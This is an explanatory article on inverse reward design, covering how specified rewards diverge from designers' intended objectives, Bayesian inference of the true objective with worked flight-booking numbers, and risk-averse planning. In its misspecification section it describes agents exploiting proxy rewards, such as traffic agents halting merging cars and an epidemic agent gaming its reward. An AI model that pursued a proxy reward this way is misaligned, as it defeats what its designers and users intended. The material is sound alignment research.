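# Inferring the intended objective from a specified reward, and combining it with the values of several people

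## Specified rewards and the objectives behind them

Inverse reward design infers what the designer of an AI system wanted, using the reward function she wrote for it. A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the system looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Designers seldom get this function exactly right. They forget things, guess at trade-offs, and test the result in only a few of the situations the system will later meet. Inverse reward design therefore treats the function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the situations she had in mind. A related problem is how one system should serve several people whose wishes differ. Researchers have mostly worked on the two problems separately, but both arise in many practical systems, because one person writes the reward and other people live with the results.

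### Policies, features and feature counts

Researchers usually describe the system's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each state, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent has. The agent is any artificial system that acts, such as a robot or a booking program. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. An MDP without its reward function is a world model, which describes how the world responds to actions but not which outcomes anybody wants.

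Designers rarely write a number for every state by hand. They choose measurable features and give each one a weight. If w stands for the list of weights and φ(ξ) for the feature totals along a trajectory ξ (one complete run through the world), the reward for that run is

r(ξ; w) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ).

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for reaching its target, loses 1 for each square of dirt it crosses and loses 3 for each square of grass. A route over six squares of dirt and one of grass scores 10 − 6 − 3 = 1. A longer route over eight squares of dirt scores 10 − 8 = 2. A policy that takes each route half the time reaches the target once and crosses, on average, seven squares of dirt and half a square of grass. Those averages (1, 7, 0.5) are the policy's feature counts. Multiplying each by its weight (10, −1, −3) and adding the results gives the expected reward, 1.5. Two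 policies with the same feature counts earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are, even if the policies differ in ways the features don't measure.

Writing a goal as a single number assumes a good deal about the goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start from preferences between gambles over possible histories and prove that a reward function of the usual kind can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four are the classical conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern: a person can rank any two gambles, her rankings contain no cycles, mixing the same third outcome into both gambles doesn't change their order, and for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. The fifth governs how preferences carry over from one time step to the next. Bowling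 and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. A linear reward fixes the exchange rates among the three, and some sensible-sounding goals can't be expressed that way. They show that constrained goals, such as getting there fast while keeping expected energy use under a limit, can violate the third and fourth axioms.

### How a specified reward goes wrong

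The specified reward, or proxy reward, is the function the designer wrote down and gave to the agent. The intended objective, or true reward, is the function that would express what the designer wants, and the agent cannot observe it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the gap with an engineer, Alice, and her robot, Rob. Alice wants Rob to drive to a target, and she expects lawns and dirt paths on the way. She trains a perception system to recognise those terrains and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava. The perception system has never processed anything like it, so it returns a meaningless label. The reward computed from that label is arbitrary, and Rob may well drive in. Lava was absent from Alice's design context, the set of environments and cases she considered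 when she wrote the reward, so she never decided that it was harmless.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward misspecification as any failure of the specified reward to preserve the ranking that the true objective would give. By that definition, a reward can have quite wrong numbers and do no harm, as long as it ranks the available options correctly. Alice's reward ranked lawns and dirt correctly, but it caused trouble when a new option appeared.

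The lava example involves a feature omitted from the reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives another example, using a simulated epidemic with data from Austin, Texas. An agent tightened or loosened social-distancing rules, and its specified reward accounted for infections and the severity of the rules but not political backlash. Larger models learned to impose restrictions early, before the public could see much sign of illness. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, so it did very well on the specified reward, but it might cause unrest in a real city.

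A designer can also include the right features but weigh them wrongly. Four of the nine rewards that Pan and colleagues tested had this flaw, including one that penalised lane changes too lightly in a traffic simulation. They list only that one as leading to a fall in true reward, compared with four of the five rewards that used a wrong measure or covered too small an area. A misweighted reward in an Atari game also did harm when they trained the agent for longer. Nine hand-built cases are too few to show which mistakes are worse in general, but they suggest that slightly wrong weights often do no serious harm.

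However, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a weight that is wrong because the designer rewards a step towards the goal as if it were part of the goal. Their smallest example has three states. The agent waits a long time in an ordinary state with reward 0, can then enter a halfway state with reward −1, and from there reaches a goal state with a large reward M, after which it returns to the long wait. Suppose the specified reward at the halfway state is M/20 instead of −1. If M is large and the wait long enough, the agent collects more specified reward by staying at the halfway state for ever than by going on to the goal. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst any policy can achieve. Designers add such intermediate rewards deliberately because they speed up learning. The example depends on a goal that the agent can reach only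 rarely and a halfway state where it can stay as long as it likes. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work.

The third failure occurs when two measures agree throughout the design context but diverge afterwards. In another version of Rob's story, he has two sensors that both identify dirt, grass and target correctly wherever Alice tests him, so it makes no difference which one her reward relies on. Then lava appears, and one sensor classifies it as grass and the other as the target. In traffic, average speed and average commute time can diverge in the same way. In the simulation by Pan and colleagues, where cars join a highway from a ramp, small models let the cars merge and slowed everyone a little. Larger models stopped the merging cars altogether. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp, but made the average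 commute much longer.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses this case as a formula. The reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what people really find acceptable, s is a spurious feature that earned reward in the original data, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. If s and q occur together in the data but diverge in deployment, optimising the mixture can shift the agent towards outputs with high s and low q. A weak optimiser may never find the outputs where the two diverge, as with the smaller merging models in the traffic simulation.

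These are all faults in the reward, but an agent can also fail when the reward is good. The essay *Reward Function Design* distinguishes the two kinds of failure. Its example of a faulty reward is a boat-racing agent that scored highly in an undesired way. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the agent's learned estimate of value departs from the reward in unfamiliar situations. Inverse reward design addresses the problem of faulty rewards.

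### The reward design problem

The distinction between an agent's reward and its designer's goal predates the concern about mistakes in specifying rewards. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) made this distinction with evolution in mind. They start with an agent, a range of environments, a set of possible reward functions, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history from the outside. The optimal reward function yields the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it.

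The reward function that leads an agent to the highest fitness need not resemble the fitness function. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated a creature on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the creature was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty creature could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, the creature drank when it should have been eating.

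Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attributed the advantage of a substitute reward to the agent's limits. Their designer wanted a simulated bird to eat worms, but the bird could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. Rewarded only for eating, it ate almost nothing. With a reward given mostly for actions it had not tried lately, it ate 0.0745 worms per step, while an agent with a proper memory of where it had searched ate 0.1153. When the limit was planning depth instead, the benefit of a substitute reward disappeared once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach food from anywhere. On this account, the designer knows what she wants, and giving the agent a reward that differs from her goal is good engineering because it compensates for the agent's limits.

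In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reversed this by treating the designer as the fallible party. They restate the set-up as a "reward design problem" with four parts: the true reward, a world model, the rewards the designer can choose from, and a model of how the agent will behave under each of them. The designer solves this problem only approximately, and for the world she has in mind, which may differ from the world where the agent ends up. The agent knows the last three parts and the reward she picked, and has to infer the true reward from them, hence the name "inverse reward design". Inverse reinforcement learning, an older relative, infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour, while this method treats the specified reward as evidence about the true one.

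The older work raises the difficulty that a designer who penalises thirst to help a clumsy learner may not care about water at all, so an agent that treated her weights as evidence of her values would misread her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the design context. The evidence is then the behaviour that the weights produce, and someone who cares only about feeding might well write a thirst penalty that gets the creature fed. This approach works only if the agent's model of how it would behave under each reward matches the designer's model.

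Recent work still poses the original, forward problem. *RDA* (2026), on automated reward design, searches for the reward function whose trained policy scores best against an instruction given as text or video. This formulation assumes a score that judges behaviour correctly, but in Alice's case nobody had such a score for lava.

### Rewards and utterances

Listeners constantly do something similar with speech. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example "some of the apples are red", which most people take to mean that not all of them are. Although the words don't entail this, listeners infer it by comparing what the speaker said with what she could have said. If she had meant all of the apples, she would have said so.

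Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe a three-layer model of how listeners interpret speakers. In their example, a speaker's friend has one of three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only, and one with neither. The speaker can say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". A literal listener who hears "glasses" considers the two faces with glasses equally likely, and one who hears "hat" is certain which face it is. The speaker chooses each phrase in proportion to how well it would inform that literal listener, so she says "hat" two times in three if her friend wears both, and always says "glasses" if her friend wears only glasses. A pragmatic listener who reasons about this speaker and hears "glasses" therefore infers a 75 per cent probability that the friend has no hat. The listener can't be certain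 because the speaker is only approximately rational.

In reward design, the designer is the speaker, an agent that maximises the specified reward is the literal listener, and an agent that asks why she chose that reward is the pragmatic listener. However, a speaker's failure to mention a hat is informative because mentioning it would have helped, while the agent learns very little from the absence of a lava penalty, since the penalty would have changed nothing on a map without lava.

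People seem to consider what others will infer from their designs. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 participants to place identical-looking keys on trays in a simulated room so that someone else could guess which door each key opened. A model of a designer who weighs the other person's likely inference against walking distance correlated with the placements at 0.954, compared with 0.316 for a model based on distance alone. The advantage was much smaller for the guesses made by 50 participants (0.949 against 0.906). Ying and colleagues tuned the models to best fit the data. The participants also knew they were designing for a person, and an engineer who writes reward weights for an optimiser may take less care over what the weights convey.

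### A flight-booking example

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates Rob's predicament numerically with a flight-shopping assistant. In the version adapted here, the agent scores flights on price in dollars, number of stops, and overnight travel (1 for an overnight flight, 0 otherwise). Every objective gives price a weight of −1, so the other weights are also in dollars. For example, a weight of −5 on stops means the traveller would pay up to $5 to avoid one. There are three candidate objectives, with weights in the order price, stops, overnight.

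| Flight | A (−1, −5, 0) | B (−1, −5, −3) | C (−1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Design context* | | | |
| $7, nonstop, daytime | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| $6, one stop, daytime | −11 | −11 | −6 |
| *Later choice* | | | |
| $6, nonstop, overnight | −6 | −9 | −6 |
| $8, nonstop, daytime | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Alice first writes C, which weights only price. The agent picks the $6 flight with a stop. She dislikes that, so she adds the penalty for stops, which gives A. The agent now picks the $7 nonstop flight, the one she wants, and she considers the job finished. Neither flight was overnight, so the question of overnight flights never came up.

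Later, the agent must choose between a $6 nonstop overnight flight and an $8 nonstop daytime flight. An agent that follows A literally compares −6 with −8 and books the overnight flight. In Mindermann and colleagues' example, Alice would pay $3 to avoid flying at night, so her intended objective is B. Under B, the overnight flight is worth −9 and the daytime flight −8. Her regret, the true value she loses compared with the best available choice, is 1. If A had been her real objective, the same booking would have been correct. Alice may have written zero for overnight travel because she was indifferent to it, or only because she never thought about nights.

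### Error and disagreement

So far Alice has both written the reward and taken the flights, but these are separate roles. The designer writes the specified reward. A principal is a person the agent acts for, and the designer may or may not be one. Ying and colleagues separate the roles in their key-placing game, where the user is the principal and the designer is an assistant. The designer already knows what the user wants, and the user has to figure out how the room works. In inverse reward design, the goal itself is hidden.

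Suppose now that Alice runs a travel office and the agent books flights for two colleagues, Ben and Chloe. Ben's preferences are B. Chloe sleeps well on planes, and her preferences are A. If the agent books only for Ben and Alice has written A, she has made an error in recording a single objective. If the agent books one flight for Ben and Chloe to share, the problem is disagreement. A describes Chloe perfectly and Ben badly, B does the reverse, and no single weight on overnight travel correctly describes what both of them want.

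The two situations can involve the same numbers. An agent that serves only Ben and gives even odds to A and B works from the same two columns of the table as an agent that serves Ben and Chloe and knows exactly what each wants. In the first case, asking Ben about night flights could settle the matter. In the second, Ben and Chloe can both answer truthfully and the conflict remains, so the agent needs a rule for weighing one person's dollar against the other's, which no amount of data about them will supply. Researchers study this second situation as a multi-principal assistance game, in which one agent serves several people and must learn their differing payoffs. In an actual travel office, the two problems would often occur together, with Alice misremembering what Ben told her and Chloe wanting something else.

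## Inferring the intended objective from a specified reward

The booking agent needs Alice's written weights, the known parts of the reward design problem, and a set of possible true rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include that set in their definition of inverse reward design (IRD). Several rewards in the set will usually fit the other information, so the solution is a probability distribution over the set. This solution relies on the researchers' assumption that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the design context.

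### The procedure

1. Record the design context. For Alice this is the choice between the $7 and $6 daytime flights.
2. Choose the candidate objectives and give each a prior, the probability it has before the agent looks at the written reward.
3. List the rewards the designer could have written. This list need not match the candidates. Mindermann and colleagues restrict the designer to weighted sums of features, while the true objective can take any form for which the probabilities are feasible to compute.
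4. Predict the behaviour that each reward on the list would produce in the design context. This is a planning problem for each reward.
5. Score each of those behaviours under each candidate objective.
6. Normalise. The scores first give the probability that a designer with a certain objective would have written the observed reward. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each objective given that she wrote it.

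### The observation model

Let v stand for the weights the designer wrote, w for the weights of a candidate objective, and M for the design context. Let μ(v) be the feature counts of the behaviour that v produces in M. The true value of that behaviour, if w is the intended objective, is the weighted sum w·μ(v). The observation model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is then

P(v | w, M) = exp(β w·μ(v)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σᵤ exp(β w·μ(u)),

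where exp(x) means e to the power x and the sum runs over every reward u that the designer could have written. If the possible rewards form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks a reward that serves her. When β is 0 she picks at random. When β is 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to write one reward as another whose behaviour is worth one unit less to her, and when β is 2, about 7.4 times. As β grows without limit she always writes one of the best rewards on the list.

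Bayes' rule turns this around. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior P(w) gives

P(w | v, M) ∝ exp(β w·μ(v)) P(w) / Z(w),

and dividing by the total over all candidates makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula therefore involves two different sums, which are easy to confuse. Z(w) runs over the rewards the designer could have written, and it has a separate value for each candidate objective. The final total runs over the candidate objectives and is a single number. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at first took one for the other and worried about "substantial confusion" at the core of the idea, then accepted the formula once they had clarified it. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the total over candidates needs no further planning, so the computational trouble lies in Z(w).

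The model also needs an assumption about how the agent will act on a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects a nearly optimal agent, which takes each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(the trajectory's specified reward). *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) adapts the model to a robot that follows an optimal trajectory for whatever reward it has. The flight calculation below uses this version, which makes the arithmetic easier.

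IRD differs from a plain model of noisy rewards because the design context M appears on both sides of its formula. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, treats the specified reward as an approximation that, given the true reward, is statistically independent of the environment. An agent with only that assumption cannot connect an error in the reward to the cases the designer was looking at. An agent using IRD can, so it can be confident about the penalty for stops and doubtful about the zero for overnight travel, even though Alice wrote both numbers in the same line.

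### The flight example

The candidate objectives are A, B and C, each with prior probability 1/3. These are also the only rewards Alice could have written, and she wrote A. In the design context, writing A or B makes the agent book the $7 nonstop flight, and writing C makes it book the $6 flight with a stop.

If A is also her intended objective, the nonstop flight is worth −7 to her and the other flight −11. With β = 1, the probability that she would write A is

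exp(−7) / [exp(−7) + exp(−7) + exp(−11)] = 1 / (2 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.495.

Rewards A and B lead to the same booking, so their terms in the denominator are equal. If C is her intended objective, the flight with a stop is worth −6 and the nonstop flight −7, so writing A would have been a small mistake. The probability that she would write A in that case is 1 / (2 + e) ≈ 0.212. The likelihoods sum to about 1.203, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior.

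| | A (−1, −5, 0) | B (−1, −5, −3) | C (−1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the flight booked if she writes A or B | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Value of the flight booked if she writes C | −11 | −11 | −6 |
| Likelihood of writing A, β = 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.212 |
| Posterior, β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Likelihood of writing A, β = 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| Posterior, β = 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

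All three candidates assign the booked flight a value of −7, so the numerator exp(−7β) is the same for each. The agent therefore learns only from Z(w), by comparing what Alice got with what she could have got. Under A and B the alternative was much worse, so her choice is unsurprising, but under C it was slightly better, and a careful designer would have taken it.

A and B tie because neither flight in the design context was overnight. The two objectives differ only in the weight on overnight travel, which is multiplied by zero in every term, so their likelihoods are identical. Raising β doesn't break the tie. Even if Alice were perfectly reliable, C's probability would fall to zero and A and B would each have probability one half. For the same reason, the posterior for the weight on lava in Rob's case equals the prior.

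By the same reasoning, if Alice had written B, with its explicit penalty of 3 for overnight flights, the agent would have booked the same nonstop flight and the posterior would again have been 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. Mindermann and colleagues note that the inference depends on a reward only through the behaviour it produces. This keeps the agent from reading meaning into an accidental zero, but it also makes the agent ignore a penalty that Alice may have chosen on purpose. A prior that favours objectives close to the written one would keep some of that information, but it would also make the agent treat accidental zeros as a little more meaningful.

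A feature can also appear in the design context without helping much to separate A from B. Suppose the $6 flight with a stop had also been overnight. Its value under B would fall from −11 to −14, and the posterior would become 0.410 for A and 0.414 for B. The overnight leg would hardly matter because the stop had already ruled that flight out. To separate A from B, Alice needs a case in which the overnight leg changes which flight she prefers.

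One reviewer asked whether the method needs the assumption that the agent chooses trajectories at random in proportion to exp(reward). The calculation above doesn't use it, since Alice's unreliability already gives every candidate some probability. Adding the assumption back changes the numbers slightly. An agent given C would book the $6 flight only 73 per cent of the time, the rewards would lead to more similar outcomes, and the posterior would be 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

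### Shifting the features

The zero point of a feature is often arbitrary. A programmer can record a fare with or without a $10 airport tax that every flight carries, and the choice shouldn't affect what the agent believes about Alice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Add the same list of numbers, s, to the feature totals of every trajectory in the design context. Each trajectory's specified reward then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of trajectories stays as it was and the agent behaves as before. Its feature counts go from μ(v) to μ(v) + s. The likelihood becomes

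exp(β w·(μ(v) + s)) / Σᵤ exp(β w·(μ(u) + s)) = [exp(β w·s) exp(β w·μ(v))] / [exp(β w·s) Σᵤ exp(β w·μ(u))].

The factor exp(β w·s) does not depend on u, so it comes out of the sum and cancels. This leaves the original likelihood, so the posterior is unchanged. Including the tax changes the values of Alice's flights under A from −7 and −11 to −17 and −21, but the likelihood depends only on their difference, which is still 4.

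The proof requires the total reward to shift by the same amount for every trajectory. Adding a constant at each step does this if the number of steps is fixed. If some trajectories take fewer steps than others, the constant rewards or penalises longer ones, and behaviour may change.

Without the division by Z(w), a candidate objective that added 100 points to every booking would wrongly look very likely, because the booked flight would score so highly under it. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the constant serves a calibration purpose.

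A and B would also tie if both flights in the design context had been overnight, because B's value for each would be 3 lower than A's and the difference would cancel in the same way. An agent can learn about a feature only if the available behaviours differ in it, so a feature present in all of them is as uninformative as one present in none.

### The cost of the normalising constant

With three possible rewards and two flights, Z(w) is quick to compute. In a realistic problem, the designer could have written any combination of weights, and the sum has a separate term for each combination. Computing each term requires solving a planning problem, because a reward's value to the designer depends on how the agent would behave under it.

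To reuse some of the work, Mindermann and colleagues plan once for each reward on the list, store a sample of the resulting trajectories, and score the same trajectories under every candidate objective. Even so, to run the full calculation exactly, they cut the space of true rewards from a million to 10,000 and used the same 10,000 as the possible written rewards, which still left 10,000 planning problems and 100 million pairs to score. The sum has few terms if the designer chooses from a short list, and their method of querying her takes advantage of this.

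Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the likelihood "doubly intractable", a term from statistics. *A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* (2017) explains that the likelihood contains a constant that nobody can compute, and that the posterior has its own constant, which typically cannot be computed either. Standard sampling methods avoid computing the posterior's constant by comparing two candidates at a time, so that it cancels. The likelihood's constant, Z(w), does not cancel because it differs between the candidates.

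*MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012) removes it with an exchange algorithm, which wanders from candidate to candidate and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Before moving from candidate w to candidate w′, the algorithm generates artificial data from w′. In reward design, the artificial data would be a reward u written by a simulated designer whose objective is w′. With a uniform prior and proposals equally likely in both directions, the move goes ahead with probability

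exp(β w′·μ(v)) exp(β w·μ(u)) / [exp(β w·μ(v)) exp(β w′·μ(u))],

or with certainty if that exceeds 1. Neither Z(w) nor Z(w′) appears. In the flight example with β = 1, a proposed move from A to C succeeds 42.8 per cent of the time and a move from C to A always succeeds, which reproduces the ratio of 0.212 to 0.495 between their likelihoods. *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) states the condition for using the method, which is that one can generate synthetic data for any candidate. For reward design this is a real restriction, since a simulated designer must work out what the rewards she considers would lead to, and that takes planning again.

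### Sampling the possible rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two other approximations. The simpler one sums over a random sample of rewards instead of all of them. Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, as Mindermann and colleagues observe, so a modest sample can still cover most of what an agent might do.

A sample can nevertheless miss a behaviour that matters. Suppose it contains only A and B. The agent never considers the flight with a stop, C appears to have had nothing better on offer, and all three candidates come out equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add one more term to the sum for each candidate, the value of the behaviour that results from optimising the candidate itself. The estimate is then

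Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·μ(w)) + Σᵢ exp(β w·μ(uᵢ)),

where the uᵢ are the sampled rewards. For candidate C the extra term brings back the $6 flight, and the posterior becomes 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24. That is still some way from the exact answer, because the sample holds only two rewards, but it points in the right direction. The correction costs one more planning problem for each candidate.

This formula is equation 3 of the paper, and it appears in three different forms across copies. In one copy, the added term is w·μ(w), with no exponential. That can't be right, because for candidate A the term would be −7 and the other terms sum to less than 0.01, so the "probability" would be negative. The version in the conference proceedings has the exponential but omits β from it. This makes no difference when β = 1. When β = 2, the added term for candidate A would be exp(−7) while its neighbours are exp(−14),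 making it about 1,100 times too large, and shifting the features would no longer leave the posterior unchanged. A third copy has both the exponential and β, which is the form given above and the only one consistent with the rest of the derivation. The errors appear to be typographical, but it is unclear from the printed formulas which form the experiments used.

### Treating the reward as demonstrations

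The other approximation replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over trajectories. It borrows from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a person takes each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(its true reward). The probability of a single demonstration with feature totals μ(v) is then exp(w·μ(v)) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)), where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ in the design context. For β independent demonstrations with those same totals, one multiplies this fraction by itself β times:

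P̂(w | v) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·μ(v)) / [Σ exp(w·φ(ξ))]^β.

The numerator is the same as in the exact posterior, and only the constant has changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret the formula as describing an agent that works out what it would do in the design context under the written reward, pretends that a person demonstrated this β times, and infers the objective from those imaginary demonstrations. A designer with a high β is treated as having given many demonstrations, though the formula also works when β is not a whole number. Shifting the features by s still doesn't change the result, because the shift multiplies both the numerator and the new constant by exp(β w·s).

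The flight example has only two trajectories. A single demonstration of the nonstop flight has probability 0.982 under A or B and 0.269 under C, which gives a posterior of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. With β = 2, these probabilities are squared, and the posterior becomes 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, compared with 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 from the exact calculation. The approximation is overconfident here, though A and B remain tied. Part of the gap arises because the approximation counts each flight once, ignoring that two of the three rewards on Alice's list lead to the nonstop flight and so gave her a good chance of ending up with it even by accident.

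The approximation can make a more serious error when the designer had no way to ask for what she wanted. Suppose the design context also contains a $9 nonstop flight with extra legroom, and consider a fourth candidate objective that matches A except that legroom is worth $5. Under this candidate, the $9 flight scores −4, the best of the three. But none of the rewards A, B and C includes legroom, so the agent would never have booked that flight, whichever reward Alice wrote. The exact calculation accounts for this and gives the written reward the same likelihood, 0.495, under the new candidate as under A. The approximation compares the $7 flight with everything on sale, so it treats the omission of legroom as evidence that Alice doesn't value it and gives a likelihood of 0.05 under the new candidate, against 0.87 under A.

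### The prior, β and the list of possible rewards

When the design context doesn't distinguish between two objectives, their relative probability comes from the prior. The ratio of B to A in the posterior therefore equals their ratio in the prior, whatever β is. If the agent starts with 0.6 on B and 0.2 on each of the others, it ends with about 0.68 on B, 0.23 on A and 0.10 on C. An objective with a prior of zero stays at zero, and an objective missing from the candidates can never be recovered. For example, if Rob's features were the red, green and blue values of the ground instead of its terrain type, there might be no set of weights that expresses what Alice thinks of lava. The reviewer who asked about the two sums also asked what to do about the prior, and conceded that there would be no universal answer.

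β sets how far the agent trusts the designer to have got the design context right. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and at β = 5 the posterior probability of C falls below 0.01. The right value can't be determined from a single written reward, so it has to come from another source, such as a record of how well the designer's earlier rewards worked. The meaning of β also depends on the units of the objective. If the agent counted fares and penalties in cents, the gap of 4 between the flights would become 400, and β = 1 would describe an almost infallible Alice. For the same reason, doubling all of a candidate's weights changes its likelihood exactly as doubling β would. Fixing the weight on price at −1, as in the flight example, removes this ambiguity by assuming that a dollar is worth the same under every candidate.

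The list of possible rewards affects the posterior even when Alice's choice stays the same, because each entry adds a term to Z(w). With β = 1, adding a fourth reward that penalises stops even more heavily, (−1, −10, 0), which also leads to the nonstop flight, moves the posterior to about 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21. Adding (−1, 0, −3) instead, which leads to the flight with a stop, moves it to about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. If every reward on the list led to the nonstop flight, the agent would learn nothing from Alice's choice of A. If nearly every reward led to the other flight, the evidence for A over C would approach 148 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 in the original example. An engineer who fills the list with a regular grid of weights is therefore also making an assumption about which behaviours a careless designer would produce by accident.

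### Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard demonstrations and written rewards as complementary ways for people to communicate goals. A reward is more practical when nobody can perform the task, and it specifies behaviour in every situation of the design context, whereas a demonstration covers one run. But people can give demonstrations in places no designer foresaw. If a driver steers round lava on the road, a method that learns from her demonstration gains information about lava that Alice's reward, written for lawns and dirt, could not convey.

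Many objectives lead to the same behaviour, and neither method can use that behaviour alone to distinguish between them. For instance, neither Alice's reward nor demonstrations on the same map could show which of Rob's two sensors she would trust if their readings differed.

The two methods differ in what the evidence rules out. A demonstrator who passes over an available flight reveals something about that flight, while a designer does so only if she could have written a reward that led to that flight. Neither method reveals much about how the options below the best one rank. Mindermann and colleagues point out that with a perfectly rational designer, IRD learns only which of the possible rewards is best. In the flight example, IRD would learn only whether Alice prefers the $7 flight to the $6 one. The calculation doesn't include the comparison she will need later, between a cheap overnight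 flight and a more expensive daytime one.

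## Acting while the objective is uncertain

The posterior leaves A and B tied, but the agent still has to book either the $6 overnight flight or the $8 daytime flight. The simplest rule is to average each flight's value over the candidate objectives, weighted by their probabilities, and book the flight with the higher average. With β = 1, the probabilities are 0.412 for A, 0.412 for B and 0.176 for C. The overnight flight is worth −9 under B and −6 under the other two, so its average is

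0.588 × (−6) + 0.412 × (−9) ≈ −7.24.

The daytime flight is worth −8 under all three candidates, so the agent books the overnight flight.

### Planning with the average objective

Because the rewards are weighted sums, averaging a trajectory's value over the candidates gives the same number as averaging the weights first:

Σ P(w) w·φ(ξ) = (Σ P(w) w)·φ(ξ).

In the flight example the averaged weights are (−1, −4.12, −1.24). The agent behaves as if it were certain that Alice would pay $1.24 to avoid flying at night, although no candidate has that weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this rule discards the uncertainty that the inference produced. The agent would make the same booking if it were almost sure that Alice didn't mind night flights but saw a 1.24 per cent chance that she would pay $100 to avoid one.

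Averaging is still the best rule if the probabilities are right and only the expected outcome matters. The overnight booking has a regret of 1 if Alice's objective is B, so its expected regret is 0.41. The daytime booking has a regret of 2 under A or C, so its expected regret is 1.18. But the probabilities of A and B come largely from the prior. The daytime flight has the higher average only when the probability of B exceeds two thirds. The prior of 0.6 on B considered earlier gave a posterior of 0.68, so it would change the booking to the daytime flight.

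### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use risk-averse planning, which means choosing actions that do acceptably under all plausible objectives. The agent draws a sample of weights w₁, …, wₙ from the posterior and picks the trajectory whose lowest value across the sample is highest:

maximise over ξ the value of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

If the sample contains all three candidates, the worst value is −9 for the overnight flight and −8 for the daytime flight, so the agent now books the daytime flight.

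Under this rule, probabilities affect only which candidates are sampled, and each sampled candidate counts in full, however unlikely it is. If B had a probability of 1 per cent, a sample of 10 would include it about one time in ten, and a sample of 500 would include it more than 99 per cent of the time. A larger sample therefore makes the agent more cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the comparison with less cautious rules to future work. One such rule, conditional value at risk, averages over the worst part of the posterior. For the overnight flight, averaging over the worst half gives −8.47, so the agent would fly by day, while averaging over the worst 80 per cent gives −7.54, so it would fly by night.

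The agent can also take the worst case separately at each time step. The score of a trajectory is then Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ), where φ(sₜ) is the feature vector of the state at step t. This is at least as cautious as taking the worst case over the whole trajectory, because a different objective can give the minimum at each step. Planning is also easier, because each state has one fixed reward. A worst case over the whole trajectory may not break down into rewards for single states, which ordinary planning methods need.

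Suppose a trip takes two bookings, and the sample contains only A and a new candidate D, with weights (−1, 0, −3), which penalises nights but not stops. The mixed option is a $6 daytime flight with a stop on the way out and a $6 nonstop overnight flight back. It is worth −11 − 6 = −17 under A and −6 − 9 = −15 under D. The daytime option is a pair of $9 nonstop daytime flights, worth −18 under both. Over the whole trip, the mixed option has the better worst case, −17 against −18. But if the agent finds the worst case for each flight separately and adds them, the mixed option scores −11 (under A) − 9 (under D) = −20, and the agent chooses the daytime pair.

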